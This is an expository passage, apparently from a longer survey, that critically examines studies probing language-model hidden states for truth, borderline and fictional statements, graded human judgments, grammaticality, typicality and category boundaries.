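Those probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and lets the researcher choose how often the set may miss the correct one. Suppose she accepts an error rate of 10% and has set aside 99 labelled statements. For each statement, she computes 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, then sorts the results. If the 90th smallest is, say, 0.6, the set for a new statement contains every label to which the probe gives a probability of at least 0.4.

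| Probability of true, false, neither | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | true |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | true or false |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | no label |

If new statements come from the same source as the 99, the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The probe can abstain by outputting several labels or none. But the 10% error limit applies to all statements together, not to each kind of set. If half the sets contain two labels and always include the correct one, the sets with a single label could be wrong 20% of the time.

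The guarantee also requires a correct label for each statement. For a man of 180 cm, the researcher would have to use a rater's verdict as the label, so the guarantee would be about predicting raters' verdicts. If she set aside only men of 160 and 200 cm, the guarantee would not cover the men in between.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested their probe on sixteen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It classified statements more accurately than the mean-difference probe and two other binary probes, and it transferred better to new subjects. They had also applied conformal prediction to the binary probes, counting any statement that didn't receive exactly one label as "neither", but those probes often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

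Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also moved hidden states along each probe's direction for "true" and measured how much more this changed the log-probability of the correct completion than that of a random one. The effect was 0.439 standard deviations for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. A probe with separate directions for truth and for whether a statement contains "not" reached 0.411, although it transferred poorly. These effects are evidence that the models use the direction for "true". The researchers didn't steer along the direction for "neither", so they didn't test whether the models use that one.

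Their claim that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites is less secure. The directions for "true" and "false" had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 is the maximum. However, each direction also depends on the "neither" statements. Suppose a network stores truth in one number, x, and the unfamiliarity of the words in another, y. True statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The linear probes that leave the widest gap between the groups have these scores:

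| What the probe separates | Score | True | False | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True from the rest | x − y | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| False from the rest | −x − y | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| True and invented from false | x + y | 1 | −1 | 1 |

True and false statements are exact opposites along x, but the probe directions for "true" and "false", (1, −1) and (−1, −1), are perpendicular because both probes also have to exclude unfamiliar words. A researcher could test this by replacing the invented statements with fictional ones. If the angle between the two directions changed a lot, that would suggest it depends partly on which statements are in the "neither" group.

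### Relabelling and its measures

Dies and colleagues trained their baseline probe to separate true statements from false, invented and fictional ones. The negative class also contained random vectors whose entries had the same averages and spreads as the real hidden states. The researchers then moved one group at a time to the positive class: the invented statements, all the fictional ones, only the fictional ones that are true in their stories, or the random vectors. Because the random vectors have no meaning, moving them shows how much the probe's verdicts change when a researcher relabels almost anything.

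If w and w′ are the probe directions before and after relabelling, the cosine between them is

cos(w, w′) = w·w′ / (|w| |w′|)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The change in b is meant to show whether the threshold has moved. On its own it can mislead, because doubling both w and b leaves every verdict unchanged but doubles b. The threshold's position along the direction is −b/|w|, which is safer to compare.

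A large rotation doesn't have to change any verdicts. In the toy network, relabelling invented statements as true changes the score from x − y to x + y. These directions are perpendicular, but true statements score 1 and false ones −1 in both cases. Only statements away from those points can change verdict. A statement at (0.2, −0.5), weakly marked as true and with very familiar words, drops from 0.7 to −0.3. One at (0.2, 0.5), with rarer words, rises from −0.3 to 0.7.

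The flips can also show that the probe direction has rotated. If only the threshold moves, all the flips in one model go the same way, because lowering it can't turn a "true" verdict into "not true". Flips both ways mean that the probe direction has changed too.

### How many verdicts flipped

The table's verdicts are all on true statements that were not in the probe's training data. The percentages combine flips in both directions across the models.

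| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4.9% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.9% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Random vectors | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The printed percentages for fictional word definitions add up to 8.2%, but the counts, 887 flips in 9,888 verdicts, give 9.0%.

Most of the flips for invented word definitions were retractions, in which the probe stopped classifying a true statement as true. These 3,233 retractions affected nearly half of the true definitions that the baseline probe had accepted. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends on familiarity. They argue that unfamiliar statements lie close to factual ones in the hidden states, so treating them as true disturbs the boundary, whereas fiction lies further away. The distances they measured between groups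 fit this account.

For cities and medicines, the random vectors, which have no meaning, flipped more verdicts than fiction did but fewer than invented names. This counts against part of the explanation, because fiction's small effect there can't be due to fiction being familiar and everything unfamiliar being disruptive.

The groups also differed in size. The word definitions included 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones. For cities, the numbers were 1,752 invented and 700 fictional, and for medicines, 1,000 and 804. Relabelling more statements should move the probe more, and the largest group produced by far the most flips. In word definitions, invented statements made up 59% of the new "true" group. Since sAwMIL keeps only the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, most of those could have come from invented statements, leaving many tokens from actually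 true statements labelled negative. That would produce retractions even if invented and true statements were not especially close. Relabelling equal numbers from each group would test this.

In Dies and colleagues' later version, which tests 21 models, invented word definitions flipped 15.0% of verdicts instead of 40.6%, and retractions fell from 32.7% of all verdicts to 4.1%. The five added models can't explain the drop, because all 21 models together produced only 522 retractions, while the original sixteen had produced 3,233. The baseline probe had also improved, accepting 82% of true definitions instead of 70%, and a better-fitting probe probably leaves fewer true statements close to its threshold. Random vectors caused retractions in 3.9% of verdicts, almost as many as the invented definitions did.

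The later version also adds invented names that imitate the spelling of fictional ones. These flipped 10.5% of verdicts on word definitions and 5.4% on medicines, compared with 12.3% and 5.9% for fiction. So with similar spelling, unfamiliar names no longer caused more flips than fiction, although they still caused slightly more retractions. Repeating the analysis one or two layers earlier or later made little difference to the order of the groups.

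The word "familiar" describes some of the fictional statements poorly. In the later version, Dies and colleagues measured familiarity as the average probability that a model assigns to the tokens of the key words. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this was 0.236 for true city statements, 0.167 for fictional ones and 0.022 for invented ones. For medicines it was 0.378, 0.057 and 0.031, so fictional drugs and diseases were nearly as improbable to this model as invented ones.

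### A different probe, a different order

With the mean-difference probe, the original sixteen models gave the opposite ranking. Relabelling fiction flipped 24% of verdicts on cities, 48% on medicines and 17% on words, while relabelling invented statements flipped only 1%, 5% and 9%. In some models, every relabelling made the probe direction nearly perpendicular to the baseline direction.

This probe's direction, like a threshold set midway between class averages, depends heavily on groups that lie far from the others. This would explain why relabelling only the fictional statements that are true in their stories flipped just 1% of verdicts on cities and medicines. Both class averages then included fiction, so its distance from the other groups largely cancelled out.

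The later version used a closely related probe and found yet another order. Random vectors caused the most retractions, from 32% of verdicts on cities to 73% on words, and invented statements again caused more retractions than fiction. Dies and colleagues regard these results as a weakness of the probe and prefer sAwMIL, partly because it is more accurate on new subjects. But both probes were applied to the same hidden states in each model, so a ranking that reverses between them can't be taken directly as a ranking of how stable the model's own beliefs are.

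### What a moving probe can reveal

Relabelling changes only the probe, so it is misleading to say that the model is "retracting beliefs", but the results are still evidence of how the hidden states are arranged. If a linear probe can move a whole group across its boundary and still classify true statements as before, some direction must distinguish that group without disturbing the rest. If many true statements flip, this suggests that fitting the probe didn't find such a direction, either because the groups are entangled or because of the fitting method. Using several probes and equal group sizes would help to tell these explanations apart.

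Which statements flip may be more informative than how many. In the later version, Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements by their hidden states and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to describe the groups. Rare words such as "rooftree" and "ptomaine" came up in 19 of the 21 models. Five models had a group of broad or unusual categories, such as violin and string or canola and oil. These look more like borderline cases than anything in the invented or fictional sets. This evidence is weak because the prompt suggested looking for ambiguity, rarity and familiarity. Having people rate the same statements would show whether verdicts flip more often on borderline ones.

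Changing the prompt, unlike changing the labels, alters the hidden states. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared the directions for truth with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in middle layers.

Dies and colleagues also ran a prompting test. They put 100 invented or fictional statements before a true one and asked the model to judge that statement true, false or neither. Of the city statements that the sixteen models had called true without any context, 59% were no longer called true after invented statements, and 43% after fictional ones. The gap was smaller for medicines (66% and 60%) and words (53% and 45%). In this test, both groups had the same number of added statements, so group size can't explain the difference. Much of the total effect could still come from adding 100 sentences of any kind. The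 later version addressed this by putting true statements before the question in the baseline, and the groups ranked in largely the same order. The prompting test is therefore better evidence than the probes are that invented statements change a model's answers more than fictional ones do.

### Borderline, fictional and unfamiliar statements

None of the relabelled statements is borderline in the strict sense. They lack a plain "true" or "false" for other reasons, which require different information.

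| Statement | Why it isn't plainly true or false | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, an adult man of 180 cm, is tall. | "Tall" leaves the case open. | No further fact about Tom |
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | The reader has never heard of either, and neither exists. | Learning what the names refer to, if anything |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | It is true in a cartoon, but there is no such city. | Saying whether the question is about the cartoon or the world |

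Even the label "neither" is debatable for names that refer to nothing. "The city of Norminsk is not located in Jamoates" could count as true, since no such city is located anywhere. Philosophers have long disagreed about such sentences, for reasons unrelated to borderline cases.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad classify a statement as "neither" when what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support the statement or its negation. A statement about an invented name meets this definition because the model has learned nothing about the name. A statement about a borderline man might meet it too, even if the model has learned everything relevant about him, so a probe trained on invented names could miss him. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements need checking against facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context.

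In a version of the experiment with borderline statements, each statement could give an adult man's height and then add "He is tall." Many people would judge the statements using the same comparison class. Suppose they clearly accept the description above 184 cm, clearly reject it below 176 cm, and are divided or undecided in between. The statements would differ only in the number, which removes most differences in familiarity. The researcher would train one probe with the borderline men labelled "not true" and another with them labelled "true", then compare how the two probes classify the clearly tall men.

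If the network stores only height, with the 5 cm error used earlier, the threshold should move from 184 to 176 cm and the probe's direction should stay the same. Among men from 184 to 210 cm, about 7% of verdicts would change from "not true" to "true", and none the other way. If the network also has a separate state for "neither", the probe's direction should rotate, as it did in the toy network when invented statements moved from one class to the other.

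Any change of labels moves a probe, so the researcher needs a control. She could relabel the men from 184 to 192 cm as "not true", making sure this band contains as many men as the borderline one. If the network only stores height, this moves the threshold by another 8 cm without changing the probe's direction. If the direction rotates more for the borderline band than for the control, that would suggest that the network treats borderline heights differently. She should try several bands, as in the protocol for "tall".

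She should also relabel a group of men whose heights the prompt leaves open (e.g. "either 160 or 200 cm"). If this rotates the probe in the same way as relabelling the borderline men, the shared state is more likely to be general uncertainty than something specific to vagueness. Repeating the comparison with "warm" and "old" would show whether the direction for borderline cases is tied to height.

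## Whether hidden states follow graded human judgments

Relabelling a probe's training data can show how a model's hidden states are arranged, but not whether that arrangement resembles people's judgments. Several studies have therefore compared readings from hidden states with graded human judgments.

A close match between a probe's output and graded human judgments can have different explanations. The output may reflect degree of membership in the concept, which levels off among clear cases, or an underlying scale such as height, which keeps rising. It may also reflect how much people are likely to disagree, which is greatest for borderline cases.

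### Possible and impossible events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent four kinds of event. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, and using fire is impossible. Chilling a drink using yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that can chill anything. At least one of these boundaries is vague, since there is no agreed line between probable and improbable events.

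To find a direction for two categories, such as probable and impossible, Lepori and colleagues took pairs of expert-labelled sentences that differed only in the relevant words. They subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then tested the directions on three other datasets, using 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

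The main baseline was the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence, since a model might simply assign low probability to sentences about unlikely events. Other baselines used random directions and principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary text.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories in the test data at least as well as sentence probability did. Results for the smaller models were mixed. Sentence probability did especially badly when an inconceivable sentence contained related words. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but the words "research" and "microscope" often occur together, whereas "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely surprising. In such pairs, the inconceivable sentence tended to get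 the higher probability, while the directions reliably ranked the two correctly. The directions therefore contain more information than how likely the wording is.

The tests so far used expert labels, which put each event in exactly one category. Lepori and colleagues next tried to predict how people's answers were distributed. They used three sets of human judgments, in which participants had sorted events into the four categories, into "possible" and "impossible", or into "total nonsense" and "not total nonsense". For each sentence, the researchers computed its position along the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable directions. They then fitted a logistic regression from these three numbers to the share of people who gave each answer, using the shares as soft labels. They tested the regression by leaving out one sentence at a time and predicting the distribution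 of answers to it.

The table gives six of their examples, with predictions based on the hidden states and sentence probabilities of Gemma-2-9B.

| Event | Actual share saying "possible" | Share predicted from the directions | Share predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
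| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

For "staying awake for five days", the event that divides people most, sentence probability comes slightly closer to human judgments than the directions do, but only because its prediction is around 60% for every event, including "cleaning a cloud". A middling prediction for a borderline event counts in a method's favor only if the method also gives extreme predictions for clear ones.

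The last three rows form a short series along a time scale. The predictions from the directions are in the right order, but they fall less steeply than people's answers. One regression covers cars, clouds and sleep, so its slope is a compromise between them and may be too shallow for any particular series.

Across the full datasets, the directions generally predicted people's answers better than the baselines. Lepori and colleagues used three measures: the correlation between predicted and actual shares, the mean squared error, and the correlation between predicted and actual entropy. Entropy is highest when people's answers are evenly divided. They point out that a method can score fairly high on the first measure just by getting the clear cases right.

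A method can correlate strongly with people's answers even if it can't put the divisive events in order. Suppose people agree completely on 80% of events, half of them possible and half impossible, and that for the remaining 20%, the share of people who call an event possible is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A method that gets the clear events right and predicts 0.5 for the rest would have a correlation of 0.96 with people's answers. Even guessing 0 or 1 at random for the divisive events would give a correlation of 0.86. Comparing entropies would reveal the random guessing, because it predicts unanimous answers to everything, but wouldn't reveal the problem with predicting 0.5, because that method correctly identifies which events divide people.

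When Lepori and colleagues plotted sentences by their positions along the directions, the categories formed clusters, and people disagreed more about the sentences between clusters. A logistic regression predicts mixed answers near its boundaries whatever the data are like, but people's actual answers were also more mixed there, which is good evidence that hidden states carry information about which events people will disagree about.

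The four-category result probably looks a little better than it should, because the directions came from all the sentence pairs in that dataset, including sentences left out of the regression. The other two datasets don't have this problem. The comparison with sentence probability is also uneven, since sentence probability gives the regression one number and the directions give it three. But random directions and principal components also gave it three numbers and did worse, so the extra numbers alone don't explain the result.

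### Disagreement about facts and about words

Predicting how much people disagree is not the same as predicting a degree of membership, because people can also disagree when they don't know the facts. Whether a person can stay awake for five days is a factual question, and some participants may have said "impossible" because they didn't know the answer. Looking it up would settle the matter, as the body mass index did for the mother who wondered whether her son was obese. But everyone knows how chilling a drink with snow works, so people who disagree over whether to call it probable or improbable probably disagree about where "probable" ends.

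Lepori and colleagues' four-category data suggest that this kind of boundary matters. When they removed one direction at a time and repeated the predictions, the entropy predictions depended most on the probable–improbable direction. However, the shares of responses in each category don't show whether individual participants were undecided. To find out, a researcher could state the relevant facts in each item and ask the same people twice.

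For the four-category data, removing any one of the three directions made the predicted shares significantly worse. This suggests that the events lie along more than one scale, rather than a single scale from probable to inconceivable, although three noisy readings of the same scale would also predict better than two. Comparisons with other human ratings make separate scales more likely. Positions along the probable–improbable direction correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, while those along the impossible–inconceivable direction correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to picture. The yes-or-no datasets needed fewer directions, and removing any one made no significant difference.

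Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the text a model generates. They gave 30 sentence openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a", to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and added a multiple of a direction to the hidden states as each model continued the sentence. Without steering, Gemma's continuations included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards "impossible" produced "new song", "video game" and "snake".

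They measured the effect by computing how surprising the new words were to the unchanged model. Surprise was lowest without steering and rose from "improbable" to "impossible" to "inconceivable", as expected. But almost any disturbance would raise surprise, since the unsteered continuations were already among the model's most likely ones. The order could also arise if the directions differ in length, because multiplying a longer vector by the same number moves the hidden state further. Random directions of matching lengths would be a useful control.

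Some continuations also didn't fit the target category. Steering Llama towards "inconceivable" after "Someone hit the ball with a" gave "hammer", "bat" and "club". Lepori and colleagues call the steering evidence preliminary. The evidence suggests that the models can use these directions when generating text, but it doesn't test whether small steps along a direction gradually change a model's judgment of whether an event is possible.

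### Preferences between two constructions

*Meaning-infused grammar* (Rakshit and Goldberg, 2025) examines whether a model also reflects how well a sentence suits its grammatical form. English speakers can say "Michael took the woman the blanket" or "Michael took the blanket to the woman", which linguists call the double-object and prepositional constructions. People have little preference between them with some verbs and phrases, and a strong preference with others. For example, "Maria asked him some questions" sounds much better than "Maria asked some questions to him".

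The study used 5,000 pairs of such sentences, built from 200 verbs. People had rated each pair on a slider with one construction at each end and no preference in the middle. Rakshit and Goldberg sorted the sentences into five levels, from the 10% with the strongest preferences to the 10% with the weakest. They averaged Pythia-1.4B's hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, then measured how far apart the two constructions were at each level.

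Rakshit and Goldberg used two measures of separation. Energy distance is twice the average distance between sentences from different constructions, minus the average distance within each construction. It is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on how often the groups occupy the same regions. To calculate it, they scattered 1,000 random points through the space, assigned every sentence to its nearest point, and compared the two constructions' shares at each point. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if no point has sentences from both constructions.

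At nearly every layer, the divergence between the constructions increased with the strength of the preference. It reached about 0.6 for the most strongly preferred sentences. Rakshit and Goldberg found the same pattern in other Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The order of the levels is more informative than the 0.6, because with so many points, small samples can look separate by chance. If 250 sentences from each construction were equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 points, the expected divergence would be about 0.54, even though both groups had the same distribution. Real sentences are not spread evenly, so the bias could be quite different. A researcher could estimate it by shuffling the construction labels.

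Differences in vocabulary are a bigger problem. At the strongest preference level, the double-object sentences come from pairs in which people prefer that construction, and the prepositional sentences come from pairs in which they prefer the other one, so the two groups contain different verbs and kinds of phrase. When people have no clear preference, the two groups' words are much more similar. The groups' hidden states, averaged over tokens, would therefore probably be further apart at the strongest level even if the model represented the constructions the same way at every level.

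Suppose one entry of a network's hidden state is 1 or −1 depending on the construction, and another records how much the words favour the double-object form. At the weakest level of preference, the two groups of sentences are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a distance of 2. At the strongest, they are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a distance of about 2.8. The separation grows by 41%, even though the entry for the construction is 1 or −1 in every sentence.

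The result is therefore hard to interpret as a degree of membership, because each of these sentences clearly belongs to one construction, even when people prefer neither version. The slider also doesn't measure how acceptable the sentences are, since people may give a pair of good sentences the same rating as a pair of bad ones. It measures how strongly people prefer one version over the other, and the hidden states may well contain information about that preference. A researcher could test this more directly by training a regression to predict the slider ratings and applying it to verbs it had not seen. She could also check whether the hidden states for the two versions of a pair, which have nearly the same words, are further apart when people's preference is stronger.

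### Grammaticality probes with two labels

Linguists distinguish grammaticality (whether a sentence follows the rules of a language) from acceptability (how good it sounds to speakers). Acceptability varies by degrees and depends partly on factors other than grammar, such as plausibility. Linguists disagree about whether grammaticality also varies by degrees. Two studies from 2026 trained probes for grammaticality using only two labels.

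Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, then made damaged copies by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling a run of five tokens. In six models, they trained logistic probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

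The probes usually distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoLA, a collection of separate English sentences, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 for the probe and 0.68 to 0.70 for probability. Sentence probability was better at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical. This suggests that the probes respond more to grammar than to meaning.

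Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used mean-difference probes on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each covering one grammatical contrast. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The share of datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for the largest version of Qwen3.

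They also checked whether the probes merely detected unlikely sentences. Training the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered average accuracy by at most 3.19 points in any model. Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.06 points less accurate on implausible ones. In other tests, the probes also picked up some information about general acceptability, but removing the part of the probe direction shared with properties such as plausibility made little difference.

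These are good reasons to think that the hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they don't show whether a sentence that people find slightly odd gets a middling score. The Llama-3.1-8B probe achieved an AUROC of 0.76 on BLiMP, a set of matched sentence pairs. That result is equally compatible with a score that falls steadily as sentences get worse and with a binary value of 0 or 1 stored with normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.

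Comparing scores across unrelated sentences is also harder than comparing them within a pair. In the same test, the grammatical sentence scored higher than its own partner about 84% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence only 76% of the time. Something besides grammaticality, such as length or vocabulary, must therefore affect the scores. Li and Kim likewise found that their probes did worse with a fixed threshold than when they compared the two sentences in a pair. A sentence with a middling score may therefore be a grammatical sentence of a kind that scores low, rather than a borderline one.

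Their threshold also depends on the sample. They subtracted the average hidden state before classifying, which puts the threshold at that average. In their balanced pairs, this is halfway between the two classes. If 90% of the sentences were grammatical, it would be nine tenths of the way from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one.

Both studies could test graded acceptability without training new probes. Wang and colleagues inserted one to five words into some sentences, but gave all the results the same label. Plotting the probe's score against the number of inserted words would show whether the score falls gradually. Comparing the scores with human ratings would be better still. Lepori and colleagues used 2,000 sentences that people had rated for grammaticality from 1 to 7, and a probe trained on two labels could be tested against those ratings. Even a perfect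 grammaticality probe should match ratings of overall acceptability imperfectly, though, because people also give implausible sentences lower ratings.

### Typicality and membership

*From Tokens to Thoughts* compares models with people on 1,049 items from 34 categories, taken from McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment and two earlier studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. It covers more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

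One test clustered the items' vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large reached 0.60, higher than many much larger models.

Another test measured typicality by the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation with people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. These figures come from the input layer, before the model has processed any context. The correlations were generally weaker at the layers that recovered the categories best. The paper concludes that models capture human categories but miss much of the structure within them.

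The weakness may come partly from the measure. A model could store typicality along some direction without placing typical birds closer to the word "bird". *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. It also cites a study that tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41. The two studies used different models and items, so we can't attribute the higher correlations entirely to the method. Still, a low similarity between two vectors is weak evidence that a model lacks information about typicality.

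More importantly for vagueness, typicality differs from degree of membership. In Rosch's data, penguins and bats both have low typicality ratings as birds, but a penguin is clearly a bird, with a membership degree of 1, while a bat is clearly not, with a degree of 0.

Weak correlations with typicality among clear members do not show that a model fails to represent membership. If a hidden state perfectly tracked how far something counts as a bird, robins and penguins would both get 1, so differences in typicality among birds would not affect the reading. A strong correlation among clear members would not be evidence that the state represents degree of membership, either.

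The clustering test doesn't measure degrees of membership either, because it assigns every item to exactly one cluster. Bookends, for example, are either in the furniture cluster or outside it. A high score also depends mostly on separating categories as different as fruit and furniture, which a model can do however it represents borderline items.

Typicality and membership are harder to separate across a wider range of items, including borderline cases and non-members. In Hampton's analysis of McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, typicality correlated at 0.89 with the share of people who said an item belonged to the category. If a probe's reading correlates at 0.7 with that share and has no other connection with typicality, it will still correlate with typicality at 0.7 × 0.89, or about 0.62. A researcher who had only the typicality ratings could easily conclude that the model represents typicality.

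The exceptions that Hampton found, such as whales and tomatoes, offer a better test. If a probe's reading follows membership, it should be lower for whales as fish than for other items with the same typicality, and higher for tomatoes as fruit. Because such exceptions are few, the researcher would do best to predict the reading from both typicality and the share of yes answers, and check whether including the share improves the prediction.

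### Scales between two extremes

Comparing an item with its category name gives a single measure of similarity. Projecting concepts onto a line between two extremes gives their positions on a particular scale, such as size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 52 category-feature pairs in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*.

Each concept's vector came from a description rather than the concept's name, because a word like "bat" has several meanings. The prompt gave Llama-3-70B example descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The vector was the hidden state from which the model predicted the word for the new description. With 24 examples in the prompt, the model named the right concept 89% of the time.

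These hidden states matched people's similarity judgments better than word vectors from FastText, an older system. For pairs of concepts, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.776 for the hidden states and 0.464 for FastText. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the hidden states predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33% for guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states capture human judgments well.

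To place animals on a scale of size, a researcher needs a hidden state a for one extreme, "small", and another, b, for "large". The position of an animal with hidden state x is then

position = (x − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

which is 0 at "small" and 1 at "large". This requires no labelled training examples, so no annotator has to decide which animals count as large. It therefore avoids the arbitrary cut that causes so much trouble for yes-or-no probes.

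The method can find a scale, but a position of 0.5 on it means halfway between the two extremes the researcher chose, not borderline large. If the researcher replaced "large" with "gigantic", the halfway point would probably move, although people would still hesitate to call the same animals large. The result also depends on what people are asked to judge. If they rate how big each animal is, a close match shows that the model orders animals by size, just as a network that stored only height could order men by height.

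Even judgments of whether "large" applies might not reveal whether a reading tracks size or membership degree, because correlations are poor at distinguishing the two. For men evenly spread from 160 to 200 cm, height has a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 1 with the earlier membership curve for "tall", which is centred on 180 cm and nearly flat at both ends. The difference shows up only at the ends. A reading of membership degree for "large" should give an elephant and a blue whale almost the same value, because both are clearly large animals, while a reading of size should give the whale a much higher one.

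## Category boundaries in the distances between hidden states

Xu and colleagues placed animals on a scale of size without labels, but they still had to choose two extremes. A researcher can look for a boundary without choosing extremes. She describes men of 165 cm, 170 cm, 175 cm and so on to the model, records the hidden state for each, and measures the distance between each state and the next. If one distance is much larger than the others, the hidden states change fastest between those two heights. She hasn't trained a classifier, so neither labels nor a penalty on large weights can have affected where this happens.

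As in a threshold sweep, though, a peak does not necessarily mean that the boundary is sharp. The table shows how much three of the invented states for "tall" change at each 5 cm step.

| Step | Height, rescaled | Membership degree | Crisp category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 to 170 cm | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 170 to 175 cm | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 175 to 180 cm | 0.125 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 180 to 185 cm | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0 |
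| 185 to 190 cm | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 |

The membership degree is graded throughout, but it changes about twelve times as much from 175 to 180 cm as from 165 to 170 cm. The crisp category changes in a single step. The difference is clearer with smaller steps. Between men 1 cm apart, the membership degree never changes by more than about 0.08, but the crisp category still changes by 1 for one such pair.

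### Categorical perception

Psychologists look for the same pattern in people. In categorical perception, people tell two stimuli apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even if the physical difference is equal. The names they give the stimuli also switch abruptly near the boundary. In the classic example, from 1957, speakers of American English distinguish a "ba" from a "da" better than they distinguish two versions of "ba" that differ physically by the same amount.

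Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, model categorical perception as distances stretching between categories and shrinking within them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, explain why training a network to classify should produce this pattern. Every layer of their model network is slightly noisy. The noise does little harm for a man of 200 cm, since mistaking him for a man of 198 cm doesn't change his classification. A small error can change the classification of a man near the boundary, so the network does best if it represents such men most precisely.

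The theory compares two quantities at each point x on the scale. F_cat(x) measures how quickly the probability of the category changes with x, and F_code(x) measures how sensitive the network's internal state is to a small change in x. Both are forms of Fisher information. The cost that training should reduce is

½ × average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

The loss is high wherever the category changes quickly but the internal state doesn't. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal conclude that an efficient network roughly matches F_code, which measures how quickly the internal state changes with the input, to F_cat, which measures how quickly the category changes.

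For two categories, F_cat is the squared slope of the probability p, divided by p(1 − p). Suppose the share of people who call a man tall follows the earlier membership curve, and a network learns to predict their judgments. F_cat is then 0.028 at 180 cm and 0.0037 at 190 cm. If F_code follows the same curve, it is 7.5 times as large at 180 cm as at 190 cm, and men near 180 cm are about 2.7 times (√7.5) as easy to tell apart as men near 190 cm. The theory predicts a broad hump for a vague concept, and a narrow peak only if the labels switch abruptly.

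Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, later showed that the greatest stretching usually falls near the boundary rather than exactly on it. The two coincide if, for example, both categories follow normal distributions with the same spread. A peak in the distances therefore shows only roughly where a network's classification changes.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the theory on images that changed gradually from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the hidden states for neighbouring images. Before training, the distances were fairly even. After the network had learned to classify digits, they peaked where its output changed from 4 to 9, and the peak was higher in deeper layers. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision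 boundaries*, found similar stretching in other image classifiers and in a network trained without labels.

In a second series, of cats and dogs, the distances in the last hidden layer peaked between the two animals, as expected. In the first layers, the largest distance came from a tongue sticking out of a mouth in some of the pictures. Distances in those layers mostly reflected differences between the images, regardless of the animal. A similar problem could arise with a series of sentences about numbers, because their written form can also change abruptly at one step.

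### The jump from one digit to two

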